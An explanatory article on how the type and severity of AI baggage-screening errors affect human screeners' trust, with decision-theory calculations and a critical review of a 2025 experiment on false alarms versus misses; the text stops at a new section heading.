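# How the type and severity of AI errors affect whether security screeners follow the system

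## Baggage screening, the errors an aid can make and what they cost

Security screeners at airports and elsewhere inspect X-ray images of bags and decide whether each bag may pass or needs a search. Software helps them by analysing each image and marking places that might hold an explosive or, in newer products, a gun or a knife. Below, "aid" means any software that advises a screener whether an image contains a threat, and often where.

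Every aid makes mistakes, such as raising an alarm over a hair dryer or missing a bomb, and these mistakes differ greatly in the harm they can do. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how the mistakes of alarms and similar systems change the way people treat later advice. People might rely less on an aid the more harm its errors could do, or they might respond instead to how often it errs, how easily they notice the errors, or what they have been told about them. Telling these possibilities apart requires a standard for what a sensible screener would do, which depends on how rare threats are, how often the aid makes each type of error, and how serious the consequences of each are.

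### The screener's task

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, divide the screener's job into a visual search for anything suspicious and a decision about what the search finds. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, report that many airports allow 15 seconds per image, and that European rules limit screeners to twenty minutes at the screen before a break of at least ten minutes. If the screener judges the bag harmless, the passenger collects it. Otherwise it goes to a secondary search, in which an officer typically tests it for traces of explosive and opens it by hand.

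Hardly any bags at real checkpoints contain threats, so airports deliberately add simulated ones. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and covert testers carry simulated weapons through the line. Together these raise the prevalence, the share of bags in which screeners encounter a real or simulated threat, to about 2–4%, according to Huegli and colleagues.

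Screeners are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets missed, and trained security officers show the effect too. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* gives two reasons. People who seldom see a target become less willing to report one, which lowers both correct detections and false alarms. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and those bursts also increased false alarms. A program's hit rate does not depend on how many threats it has recently processed,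 which is one reason to give screeners an aid.

### What the aids do and where airports use them

The established aids detect only explosives, drawing a red frame around any area of the image that might contain them. Systems that meet the European standard C2 detect 75–90% of explosives and have a false alarm rate of 6–20%, according to Huegli and colleagues. Airports that use them may let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the line but makes the images harder to read. Screeners still have to find guns and knives themselves. In April 2024, Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers' luggage* (2024) described the same division of work in the United States.

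Newer software, called automated prohibited items detection (APIDS), covers these items too. *AI in Airport Security*, a guidebook for US airports (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), explains how a typical system works, using the screening of airport workers as its example. Vision algorithms first convert the raw data from an X-ray scanner or a computed tomography (CT) scanner, which produces a three-dimensional image, into a form that later stages can use. Neural networks then separate shapes that resemble objects of interest from the surrounding clutter. Classifiers compare these shapes with known prohibited items, and statistical methods flag unusual shapes that match nothing known. Each candidate receives a confidence score, and a threshold on that score determines which ones go to a person for review.

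APIDS moved into daily use in 2025 and 2026. SeeTrue (2026), which sells such software, obtained Dutch certification in April 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it had a certificate from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) for two CT scanner models. Frankfurt Airport regularly uses APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners, which its operator, Fraport, calls a European first in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*. The scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) announced its own ECAC certificate in April 2026.

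CT scanners are now installed at more than 250 US airports, according to PlanetWare's *TSA's Major Upgrade Offers A More Convenient Method Of Airport Security Screening*, though a travel site is not the best authority on this. SeeTrue (2026) reported in July that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the American checkpoints, had certified the company's software for one of these scanners. By then, SeeTrue had installed it in lanes for pre-vetted passengers at Indianapolis and at airports serving World Cup host cities. These are company statements, and neither Fraport nor Smiths Detection gave a hit rate or a false alarm rate. The older figures for explosives detection remain the better guide to the size of the errors.

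Airports differ in what they do after an alarm. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener studies the marked spot, decides whether the alarm is real and sends only the bags that still look suspicious to a search. Frankfurt uses this approach and leaves the final decision to its staff. TSA (2024) likewise explains that an officer can rotate the CT image for a better view, which reduces the number of bags that need checking. Under an automated decision, every bag on which the aid alarms goes to a further search, and a screener who doubts the alarm cannot overrule it.

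Smiths Detection promotes an arrangement that takes away the opposite freedom. In what the company calls alarm-only viewing, operators look only at images in which the software has found something. If the aid misses a threat, no human looks at the image. Screeners can choose whether to follow an aid only where they see the image and may overrule the advice, and each of these arrangements removes that choice for one kind of advice, either an alarm or a clearance.

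### False alarms, misses and what screeners do about them

A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless bag, and a miss occurs when the aid reports no threat, or gives no alert, on a bag that contains one. Aids that mark a location can also produce a miscue, a mark on a harmless spot when the real threat is elsewhere in the image. A screener who checks the marked spot, finds a hair dryer and clears the bag lets the threat through. A simple tally would still count the miscue as a success, because the bag was dangerous and the aid raised an alarm.

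Two rates describe an aid's performance. Its hit rate is the share of dangerous bags on which it alarms, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags on which it alarms. Neither tells a screener how seriously to take the alarm on the screen at this moment. That depends on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. The corresponding figure for silence is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of "no threat" reports that are correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, derive both from the two rates and the prevalence by Bayes' theorem:

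PPV = (prevalence × hit rate) / [prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate]

NPV = [(1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate)] / [(1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate) + prevalence × (1 − hit rate)]

In a test that Huegli and colleagues gave to airport screeners, the values for explosives were a prevalence of 4.2%, a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. At these rates, one would expect the following numbers in 1,000 bags.

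| | Aid alarms | Aid silent | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat in the bag | 31.5 | 10.5 | 42 |
| No threat | 86.2 | 871.8 | 958 |
| Total | 117.7 | 882.3 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 31.5 / 117.7, or about 27%. Almost three alarms in four are therefore false, although the aid classifies about 90% of all bags correctly. The NPV is about 98.8%, so about 1.2% of the bags that raise no alarm hold a threat. The 90% accuracy is weak evidence that the aid is useful, because an aid that never alarmed would classify about 95.8% of these bags correctly and find no threats.

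People can respond differently to an aid's alarms than to the absence of one, and in 2004 Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, named the two responses compliance and reliance. Compliance is treating a bag as dangerous when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance is treating a bag as safe when it doesn't. Both terms apply whether the aid is right or wrong. A screener who clears a bomb because the aid raised no alarm has relied on it, so high reliance is not necessarily good. Agreement covers both terms and means accepting the aid's advice whether or not it raises an alarm.

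Compliance and reliance need separate names because overall agreement can hide a large change in one of them. In the example, the aid alarms on about 12% of bags. If a screener who used to obey every alarm starts ignoring half of them, but responds to silence as before, compliance halves while agreement drops by only six percentage points. Psychologists call such a fall in compliance after many false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Meyer's analysis, as Wiczorek and colleagues present it, also implies that compliance should depend on the PPV but not the NPV, and reliance on the NPV but not the PPV, since the odds that a bag is safe when the aid is silent have no bearing on a bag that has set off an alarm.

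### The alarm threshold

An aid's errors depend partly on the threshold chosen for flagging a bag. The aid scores dangerous bags higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so any threshold puts some bags on the wrong side. A lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless bags. Sterchi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in human observers, who can shift their own criterion for calling a bag suspicious. An observer who called every bag suspicious would have a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%. According to the federal audit office GAO, American detection standards specify both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate.

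Suppose that the scores for dangerous and harmless bags follow two normal distributions of equal spread, the simplest model in signal detection theory. An aid with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9% could then reach a hit rate of 90% by lowering its threshold, but its false alarm rate would rise to about 23%. At the same prevalence, the PPV would drop from 27% to about 15%, and the share of bags without an alarm that hold a threat would fall from 1.2% to about 0.6%. Screeners would have less reason to believe an alarm and more reason to trust the absence of one, even though the aid would be no better or worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

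Designers usually choose the lower threshold because a miss can be a catastrophe and a false alarm is mostly a nuisance, although there are exceptions. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, call this attempt to minimize misses the fail-safe approach and note that it makes most decision aids prone to false alarms.

### Severity is not the same thing as type

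The type of an error depends on what the aid reported and what the bag contained. Its severity is how much harm it would do if nobody corrected it. A missed bomb and a missed pocketknife are errors of the same type but very different severity. False alarms also vary in severity. Most delay a passenger for some minutes at the search table, but one that led the police to clear a terminal would do far more harm than many missed pocketknives.

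An incident at Cologne/Bonn Airport gives some idea of how much delay a screening failure can cause. Connor (2026), in *Germany*, a news story for the broadcaster DW, reports that on 13 February 2026 new baggage scanners reportedly returned a bag to its passenger after staff had seen suspicious items in it, clearly flagged on the monitors. The passenger took it and disappeared into the secure area. Police cleared the security zones of both terminals, and departures stopped for around two and a half hours, which affected about a dozen flights and some 800 passengers. The failure came after the flag, so no aid had missed anything, and apparently no one was in immediate danger. The delay still amounts to as much as 2,000 passenger-hours. If a needless search takes five minutes (a guess), that equals 24,000 needless searches.

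A bomb that gets onto an aircraft can do enormous harm, while many forgotten pocketknives that slip through presumably harm nobody. The cost of a miss is therefore an average over very unequal outcomes, and nobody knows it precisely.

An experiment that compares an aid that raises false alarms with one that misses threats varies the type of error and, in most settings, its severity. It also varies how visible the error is, because a search exposes a false alarm within minutes, while a missed threat may leave the checkpoint unnoticed. Any of these could cause a difference in screeners' behaviour. To isolate severity, an experimenter has to hold the type of error fixed and vary the harm.

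### When a bag deserves a search

Suppose that a screener has only the aid's advice and cannot see the image. Write C_FA for the cost of searching a harmless bag and C_miss for the cost of clearing a dangerous one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing and that a search finds any threat there is. Given the advice, the bag contains a threat with probability P(threat | advice). A search then has an expected cost of [1 − P(threat | advice)] × C_FA, and clearing the bag has an expected cost of P(threat | advice) × C_miss. The search is the cheaper option when

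P(threat | advice) × C_miss > [1 − P(threat | advice)] × C_FA,

which rearranges to

P(threat | advice) > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The probability on the left is the PPV after an alarm and 1 − NPV after silence. Only the ratio of the costs matters.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a bag is worth searching when the chance that it holds a threat exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The screener should therefore search only the alarmed bags, where the chance is 27%, and not the silent ones, where it is 1.2%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1%, and the screener should search the silent bags too. The aid's advice then makes no difference to what the screener should do. The totals for 1,000 bags, in units of one needless search, confirm this.

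| Policy | Needless searches | Threats missed | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search no bag | 0 | 42 | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| Search alarmed bags only | 86 | 10.5 | 611 | 1,136 |
| Search every bag | 958 | 0 | 958 | 958 |

Searching the bags that trigger an alarm and clearing the rest is the best policy for any cost ratio between about 2.7 and 83. Below that range, even bags that trigger an alarm are not worth searching, and above it, every bag is. At a ratio of 50, disregarding an alarm is a serious mistake, even though alarms are wrong three times out of four and may seem worth ignoring.

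The same calculation shows why designers have this preference and when it can go wrong. With the lower threshold from above (hit rate 90%, false alarm rate 23%), the cost of searching every alarmed bag and no others falls from 611 to about 430 at a ratio of 50, provided screeners keep obeying the alarms. If the extra false alarms lead them to ignore just over one alarm in ten, regardless of whether it is right, the saving disappears. If they ignore half, the cost rises to nearly 1,270. Whether an aid should be prone to false alarms therefore depends on how screeners react to them, which can't be determined from the software alone.

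The result depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 holds a threat, which is still probably far too high for bombs. About one alarm in 1,200 is then correct, and about one in 36,000 bags without an alarm holds a threat. If a miss is 50 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the screener should now search no bags, even after an alarm. Searching after an alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm, and searching bags without an alarm only if it is more than about 36,000 times as bad. Each tenfold drop in prevalence raises both limits about tenfold. The upper limit stays about 30 times the lower one, because their ratio depends only on the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate. Airports that search on alarms at real prevalence are in effect treating a missed bomb as many thousands of times worse than a needless search, which seems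 reasonable.

Laboratory studies often show threats far more frequently than checkpoints do. Wiczorek and colleagues, for example, put a target in half of their images. At that prevalence the example aid would have a PPV of 89%, and more than one in five of the images it did not flag would contain a threat. A participant should therefore distrust the absence of an alarm at any cost ratio above about 3.6. The same response to the same software can be sensible in the laboratory and foolish at a checkpoint, or the reverse.

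Real screeners also see the image, and what they see should change the probability that the bag is dangerous. This change is easiest to calculate using odds. The new odds equal the odds given the advice, multiplied by how many times more likely the image would be if the bag held a threat than if it did not.

At a cost ratio of 50, the screener should clear an alarmed bag only if its image is at least 18 times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from a dangerous one. A clear view of an ordinary hair dryer under the red frame might meet that threshold, but a dark tangle of cables would not. If the bag raised no alarm, an image 1.7 times as likely to come from a dangerous bag as from a harmless one is enough to warrant a search, so even mild suspicion justifies one. A screener who overrules the aid is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. The calculation assumes that screener and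 aid fail independently, but both work from the same image, so they may both miss a well-hidden bomb. In that case, a screener who finds nothing in a difficult image has learned less than the calculation implies.

### What the benchmark predicts

More false alarms should lower compliance. If the false alarm rate in the example doubles to 18%, the PPV falls from 27% to about 15%. The screener may then dismiss an alarm if the image is at least 9 times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from one with a threat, down from 18 times. A screener without the image should still search every bag that raises an alarm, because 15% is far above the 2% threshold. Reliance should hardly change, because the share of bags that hold a threat but raise no alarm rises only from 1.2% to 1.3% of all bags without an alarm.

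Misses should lower reliance. If the aid misses half of all threats instead of a quarter, the chance that a silent bag contains a threat doubles to about 2.4%. At a cost ratio of 50, that is high enough to justify searching the bag even if the screener hasn't looked at the image. The PPV also falls, from 27% to about 20%, because there are fewer correct alarms. Meyer's separation is exact when an experimenter varies the PPV and the NPV one at a time. When the miss rate or the false alarm rate varies instead, some spillover is reasonable. At low prevalence, this should mostly be misses affecting compliance, with false alarms scarcely affecting reliance.

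Compliance should rise and reliance should fall as misses become worse relative to false alarms, and the reverse should happen as false alarms become worse. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 50 times, the evidence needed to dismiss an alarm doubles, from a factor of 18 to about 37, and the screener should search a bag the aid did not flag unless the image gives at least slight evidence that it is harmless. These predictions concern the severity of future errors. A serious miss in the past gives a screener reason to respond differently only to the extent that it shows that the aid misses more often, or that a miss is worse, than the screener had thought.

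## The 2025 experiment in which a screening AI raised false alarms or missed threats

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, put both types of error into a simulated baggage task and tracked how people treated the AI aid before, during and after the errors. About half of the participants saw the aid raise three false alarms, and the rest saw it miss three prohibited objects. Those who had seen misses agreed with the aid slightly more often afterwards and credited it with more integrity. Although a missed weapon is usually the worse error, this result gives little support for the idea that people forgive dangerous mistakes more readily than harmless ones, because the two groups also differed in several ways other than the danger of the errors.

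### The task and what it paid

The researchers, most of them at Arizona State University, recruited 281 members of the public living in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a tutorial, a quiz and two practice bags, each participant judged 39 X-ray images with an aid that either named a prohibited object or reported that it had found none. The images came from SIXray, a public collection whose labelled objects are guns, knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors.

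For each bag, participants first stated whether they agreed with the aid. They could then open the bag, which revealed every prohibited object inside but delayed the next bag by 10 seconds. If they left it closed, they submitted the aid's result if they had agreed with it, or their own answer if they had not. Unless they opened the bag, they did not learn during the task whether they or the aid had been right. A clock counted down from 30 minutes, and participants did not know how many bags remained.

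Participants received $8 plus $0.15 for each bag they judged correctly, up to $5.85. An answer counted as correct only if it included every prohibited object in the bag and no others. Participants therefore lost the same 15 cents whether they overlooked a gun or reported one that wasn't there, whereas airports that search bags when an alarm is raised act as if a miss were many thousands of times as bad as a false alarm.

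The bonus gave people little reason to open a bag they felt fairly sure about. The study took 29 minutes on average, so the base pay was about 4.6 cents for every 10 seconds. For someone who values time at that rate, opening a bag is worthwhile only if the chance of misjudging it unopened exceeds about 31%. In a pilot study, people working without an aid judged 91.3% of bags correctly, so their average chance of a mistake was about 9%. The break-even point was the same whether or not the aid had raised an alarm.

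During the tutorial, the researchers told participants that the aid was 84.7% accurate. People in the pilot did well enough alone that participants could reasonably have thought they were more accurate than the aid. During the session, the aid was right about 36 of the 39 bags, or 92.3%. At the stated accuracy, it would have made about six errors instead of three. This may be one reason most trust ratings were higher at the end of the session than at the start, despite the errors.

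### Twelve correct results, three errors, 24 correct results

The aid was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Wang and colleagues call these phases trust formation, trust violation and trust repair. They created the errors by choosing images that were easy to judge and replacing the aid's correct result with a wrong one. In the pilot, three errors in a row lowered agreement with the aid more than a single error did, but agreement recovered in both cases.

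Each participant saw only one type of error. The researchers left out miscues and mislabelled objects (such as a knife reported as a wrench) to keep the comparison simple.

Wang and colleagues also varied how the aid explained its results, which made 14 conditions in total. Twelve combined one of the two error types with one of two visual explanations and one of three rules for showing them: with every bag, only with difficult bags, or only on request. The other two conditions, one for each error type, had no explanations. Each condition had about 20 people. They dropped one participant who had agreed with all three wrong results, which left 280.

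Of the 36 bags that the aid judged correctly, 24 contained a prohibited object, a far higher proportion than at a real checkpoint. Adding the three errors gives the following record for each group over the whole session.

| | False alarm groups | Miss groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with a prohibited object | 24 of 39 (62%) | 27 of 39 (69%) |
| Alarms that were correct | 24 of 27 (89%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
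| "Nothing found" results that were correct | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| All results that were correct | 36 of 39 (92%) | 36 of 39 (92%) |

Participants in the false alarm groups therefore had reason to become slower to comply when the AI raised an alarm, while those in the miss groups had reason to become slower to rely on it when it raised no alarm.

### Agreement with the aid

Wang and colleagues did not measure compliance and reliance separately. They recorded only agreement, which they called compliance.

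Overall, agreement with the aid fell sharply during its three consecutive blatant errors and recovered fully once they stopped. The odds of agreeing are the share of bags on which people agreed with the aid divided by the share on which they did not. Among the 121 participants who received explanations either with every bag or not at all, these odds were about 73 times as high in the first phase as during the errors, and about 87 times as high in the last phase as during the errors. If people agreed with the aid on 90% of the first 12 bags (an assumed figure), these ratios imply about 11% agreement during the errors and 91% afterwards.

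People who never used the aid would produce much the same swings in agreement, so the swings are not good evidence that trust collapsed and returned. Someone who ignored the aid and judged 91.3% of bags correctly, like the unaided people in the pilot, would agree with about 91% of the aid's correct results, because both are usually right, and with almost none of its obvious errors. Agreement shows that someone deferred to the aid only if they would otherwise have judged the bag differently, which was rarely the case with these bags.

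While the aid was making errors, participants agreed with it at similar rates whether the errors were false alarms or misses. In the last phase, participants who had seen misses agreed with the aid more often than those who had seen false alarms (odds ratio 1.209, 95% confidence interval 1.004 to 1.458, p = 0.045). This comparison covers 232 of the participants who received explanations.

An odds ratio of 1.2 is a small difference when agreement is very high. If the false alarm groups agreed on 90% of the last 24 bags, their odds of agreement were 9 to 1. Multiplying by 1.209 gives the miss groups odds of 10.88 to 1, or 91.6% agreement, with a confidence interval of 90.0% to 92.9%. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is one extra agreement in every 63 bags, or about 0.4 of a bag per person over the whole phase. If the baseline had been 80%, the miss groups would have reached 82.9%.

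The result is also statistically fragile. The researchers compared the error types in three phases and on several other measures, but the interval and p-value match those of a single unadjusted test. Correcting for the three phases alone would require a p-value below about 0.017. The odds ratio also compares the groups only after the errors and does not account for any difference that already existed between them.

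The type of error did not significantly affect how many bags participants judged correctly (p = 0.237). More agreement with the aid should have led to slightly better answers, since the aid was right about every bag in the last phase, but participants who disagreed could still open the bag and correct themselves.

### Opening bags and asking for explanations

The groups' behaviour differed much more while the aid was making errors. The odds of opening a bag were 3.438 times as high when the aid raised a false alarm as when it missed a threat (95% confidence interval 2.309 to 5.120). If people opened 20% of the bags with a miss, they would open about 46% of those with a false alarm. The difference disappeared in the last phase.

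Wang and colleagues offer several reasons. An alarm calls for action, whereas silence does not, and a false alarm may leave people wondering what triggered it. They also think that the visual explanations, which accompanied alarms only, made people more cautious. A simpler reason is that participants can confirm a miss by eye more easily than a false alarm. Participants who spot a gun that the aid missed know the aid is wrong and gain nothing by opening the bag, but if it reports a knife they can't see, they may have overlooked it and can only be certain by opening the bag.

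The difference was larger still for requests for explanations. This comparison includes only the 71 people, after exclusions, who could choose whether to see an explanation. During the errors, the odds of asking for one were 30.318 times as high for false alarms as for misses, with a wide confidence interval of 11.778 to 78.039. For example, a request rate of 20% after misses would correspond to 88% after false alarms. Requests rose above their earlier level when the aid raised false alarms and fell below it when the aid missed objects.

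The fall can be explained without reference to danger. When the aid reported nothing, its explanation was a sentence stating that it had found nothing resembling a prohibited object. Participants had typically seen about four correct clearances before the errors occurred, and could have learned that asking for an explanation of a clearance was pointless.

Because of the experiment's design, some of the change in both measures between phases may reflect how people treat alarms and clearances in general, even correct ones. In the first phase, about two thirds of the aid's results were alarms. During the errors, the miss groups saw only clearances and the false alarm groups saw only alarms. Comparing missed objects with correct clearances, and false alarms with correct alarms, would isolate the effect of an error, but Wang and colleagues do not report these comparisons in the article.

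Opening more bags may also have affected how often the false alarm groups later agreed with the aid. Participants who opened a bag after a false alarm saw proof that the aid was wrong. Those in the miss groups opened fewer bags and more often had to judge by sight alone. If proof of an error reduces trust in an aid more than a strong impression of one does, the false alarm groups would agree less afterwards, regardless of which error they considered worse.

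### What participants thought of the aid

Participants rated the aid on a standard twelve-item questionnaire before and after the task. At the end, those who had seen misses were more likely to say it had integrity (odds ratio 4.533, 95% confidence interval 1.508 to 13.631) and less likely to call it harmful (odds ratio 0.431, 95% confidence interval 0.192 to 0.967). They also seemed somewhat less wary of it, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052).

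The harm rating is the hardest finding to reconcile with the idea that people respond to the severity of errors, because an aid that misses weapons should seem more harmful than one that sometimes raises false alarms. But the researchers analysed each statement separately, and neither the harm result nor the integrity result would remain significant after a strict correction for twelve tests. The integrity result comes closer, with a p-value of 0.007 against a corrected threshold of about 0.004. No one came to harm in the simulation, and most participants had noticed the missed objects themselves, so they may have been rating how annoying or puzzling the aid was to work with.

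Participants who received explanations only on request reported more confidence and trust in the aid at the end of the experiment than those who received them with every bag, and they rated it more dependable. Yet the rule for showing explanations had no significant effect on agreement with the aid (p = 0.928). Higher ratings after misses are therefore weak evidence that people would follow the aid more.

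### Saliency maps and similar instances

The visual explanations changed how often people accepted wrong advice, so they matter for interpreting the error types. They were saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that contributed most to a result. Wang and colleagues made them with class activation mapping, which combines a neural network's internal feature maps, weighting each by how strongly it counts towards the reported object. Participants saw a darkened X-ray image with the most influential area highlighted, and a sentence saying that the aid had used that area.

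The other explanation, similar instances, showed participants the two training images most similar to the object the aid reported, such as two images of pliers if it reported pliers. Both methods apply to an object that the aid reports. For a clearance, a saliency map would highlight an empty or harmless area, and similar instances would show other harmless items. The researchers expected such pictures to confuse people, so they used only text for clearances.

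When the aid was wrong, participants who saw saliency maps had much lower odds of agreeing with it than those who saw similar instances (odds ratio 0.300, 95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.555). For example, if participants who saw similar instances agreed with 15% of the wrong results, those who saw saliency maps would agree with about 5%. Participants who saw similar instances also made significantly fewer correct final decisions on these three bags.

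The likely reason is that a saliency map lets people check the aid's answer. If the highlighted area contains a hair dryer, they can see the mistake. Similar instances are harder to use for checking because the examples always come from the category the aid reported. An aid that mistakes a harmless object for pliers will still display two real pairs of pliers, chosen because they resemble the object. This makes the error look more plausible and doesn't show what else the object might be. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies with better results for this kind of explanation had shown examples from several categories.

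It is less clear whether saliency maps improve on no explanation. Among participants who received explanations with every bag or with no bags, those shown similar instances agreed with the aid more often than those shown saliency maps or no explanations. Agreement did not differ significantly between the saliency-map and no-explanation groups (p = 0.496). The researchers also did not find that the effect of the explanations depended on the phase in this smaller sample (p = 0.203). The difference between the two types of explanation may have arisen because similar instances made people more credulous, rather than because saliency maps made anyone more careful.

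The difference between the two displays should come entirely from false alarms, since both displays used text when the AI missed a threat. The statistical model allowed the effect of each display to vary by phase but not by error type, so the published estimate averages over false alarms and misses. If the difference did come from false alarms alone, the effect on those was larger than the estimate.

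### Do people forgive the more dangerous error?

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement after false alarms mainly to the explanations, which showed participants specifically what the aid had got wrong. They do not argue that people are lenient towards dangerous errors, though readers could infer this from the word "severity" in their title and their remark that participants rated the aid better after misses, although misses are worse. Earlier experiments with different aids had also often found that false alarms reduce people's use of an aid more than misses do.

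The result shows forgiveness only if participants regarded the misses as worse than the false alarms. The researchers assumed they did, based on the type of error. Both errors counted equally toward the bonus, whereas some other experiments charge participants more for one error than for the other. Participants answered questions about risks and benefits at the end, but Wang and colleagues do not report the answers in the article. Some participants surely imagined what a gun on an aircraft could do. Others may have been thinking about 15 cents and the clock, in which case they had no reason to consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

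The mix of alarms and clearances in the last phase could by itself produce a gap in total agreement between the false alarm groups and the miss groups. Two thirds of the bags contained a prohibited object, so about 16 of the last 24 results were alarms and eight were clearances. People who had become wary of alarms therefore had twice as many occasions to disagree as people who had become wary of clearances. If a false alarm lowered compliance with alarms by three percentage points and a miss lowered reliance on clearances by the same amount, total agreement would fall by two points in the false alarm groups and by one point in the miss groups.

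A participant who simply counted the errors could show the same tendency. After 15 bags, the false alarm groups had typically seen 11 alarms, of which three were wrong (27%), and the miss groups had seen seven clearances, of which three were wrong (43%). Someone who doubted later advice at the same rates would doubt 4.4 of the 16 remaining alarms after false alarms, and 3.4 of the eight remaining clearances after misses. Misses would give more reason to distrust each clearance, but total agreement would still be higher in the miss groups. These figures leave out what people saw in the images and how the record improved as the aid kept being right, so they don't predict the size of the gap. They do show that a sensible response to error frequency could produce higher agreement after misses. Reporting compliance and reliance separately would resolve much of the uncertainty about the cause.

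At the real prevalence of threats, the mix of results would be reversed, and nearly all would be clearances. Lower reliance on clearances would then affect many more bags than lower compliance with alarms, so the same reactions to errors could make total agreement fall further after misses than after false alarms.

The explanations also differed between the groups, but the experiment tests the researchers' account of them less directly than it might seem to. All three errors occurred on easy bags, so the participants who received explanations only with difficult bags, about 80 people, saw no explanation of any of the errors. If the visual explanations caused the lower agreement after false alarms, the effect should be weak or absent among these people. The researchers' model did not allow the effect of error type to differ between the rules for showing explanations, and they report no such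 comparison in the article.

The two conditions without explanations offer a cleaner test, because if people in them also agreed more after misses, the explanations could not be the whole reason. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison in the article either. They used these conditions to measure the effect of giving explanations, and they posted more detailed statistics on the Open Science Framework, a public research repository.

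With only about 20 people for each error type, however, this test would have little power. At 90% agreement, the odds ratio would have to reach about 1.5 to be significant, even if everyone were equally inclined to agree. Adding the participants who saw explanations only with difficult bags would bring the total to about 120 and lower the threshold to roughly 1.3. The test could still miss an effect as small as 1.2, so a null result in these groups would not confirm the researchers' account.

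The imbalance in the explanations may nevertheless resemble that in real products. An aid can easily show what triggered an alarm, but there is usually nothing to show when it finds nothing. If explanations do make false alarms more memorable than misses, they could shift screeners' behaviour in the same direction at a checkpoint. Because this effect would come from how visible each error is, a designer could change it by changing the display.

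The choice of missed objects also limits the comparison. The researchers chose objects that an untrained person would notice, because an error that nobody notices cannot affect trust. But a miss that the screener catches does no damage. In practice, the dangerous misses are those that get past both the aid and the screener, who may never hear of them. Participants could see for themselves what the aid had missed, and they might react very differently if someone told them a day later that they and the aid had both let a gun through.

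The researchers excluded one participant who accepted three obvious errors in a row, concluding that this person had not been paying attention. Accepting obvious errors could also reflect extreme deference, so excluding people for their answers during the errors removes part of the behaviour under study. Excluding one person can have changed little, since three answers make up less than 1% of those given to either type of error. In the analyses of error type, the researchers also left out eight people who could ask for explanations but did not view them both before and after the errors. This selection depends partly on how people behaved after seeing the errors, so it could have affected the two groups differently. The result was close to the significance threshold (p = 0.045), so even a few exclusions could matter.

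The experiment's best-supported finding about error types is that people checked more when the aid raised a false alarm. The results also make it unlikely that a few obvious misses drastically reduce how often people agree with an otherwise accurate aid. The experiment can't separate the effect of an error's danger from the effects of its type, its explanation or how often the error later gives people a reason for doubt.

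### The field study with security officers

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trained officers may respond differently from members of the public. Professionals may be more sceptical of an aid's advice to begin with, and they know the consequences of missing a weapon. The researchers announced that they had begun a field study with TSA officers, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

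The study may have had funding problems. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the online experiment and also supported the Center for Accelerating Operational Efficiency at ASU, which the study's last author, Ross Maciejewski, directed. According to NOTUS's *DOGE Cuts Off Funds to Congressionally Mandated National Security Centers*, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office had ended funding for at least seven such university centres by 8 April 2025. The ASU centre's executive director, who was developing a planning tool with the TSA, told NOTUS that the team had been ordered to stop work. ASU News' *From homeland security hub to enduring legacy* (2025) confirms that the centre closed that year.

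The field study may not have ended. Wang and colleagues still called it ongoing in their October 2025 article, published six months after the cuts, though they may have written that sentence earlier.

A related project at the centre ended early. CAOE's *CHIMERAS* describes plans to examine how the order of human and AI decisions, and different explanations, affect baggage screening and face matching. The team intended to work with online participants and expert users, and later to run tests in person at airports. Myke Cohen, the doctoral student who led the project, wrote on Bluesky in April 2025 that federal decisions had cut it short (Cohen, 2025).

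## Aids prone to false alarms compared with aids prone to misses

The slightly lower agreement after false alarms in that experiment has precedents. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have compared aids that mostly raise false alarms with aids that mostly miss things, and several concluded that false alarms do more damage. In their experiments, misses made people less willing to trust the aid's silence, while false alarms made them less willing to trust both its alarms and its silence. This asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, under which a screener should judge alarms by the PPV and silence by the NPV. The experiments set out to vary the type and number of errors but not their consequences, so they provide only indirect evidence about severity.

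### The gauge experiment

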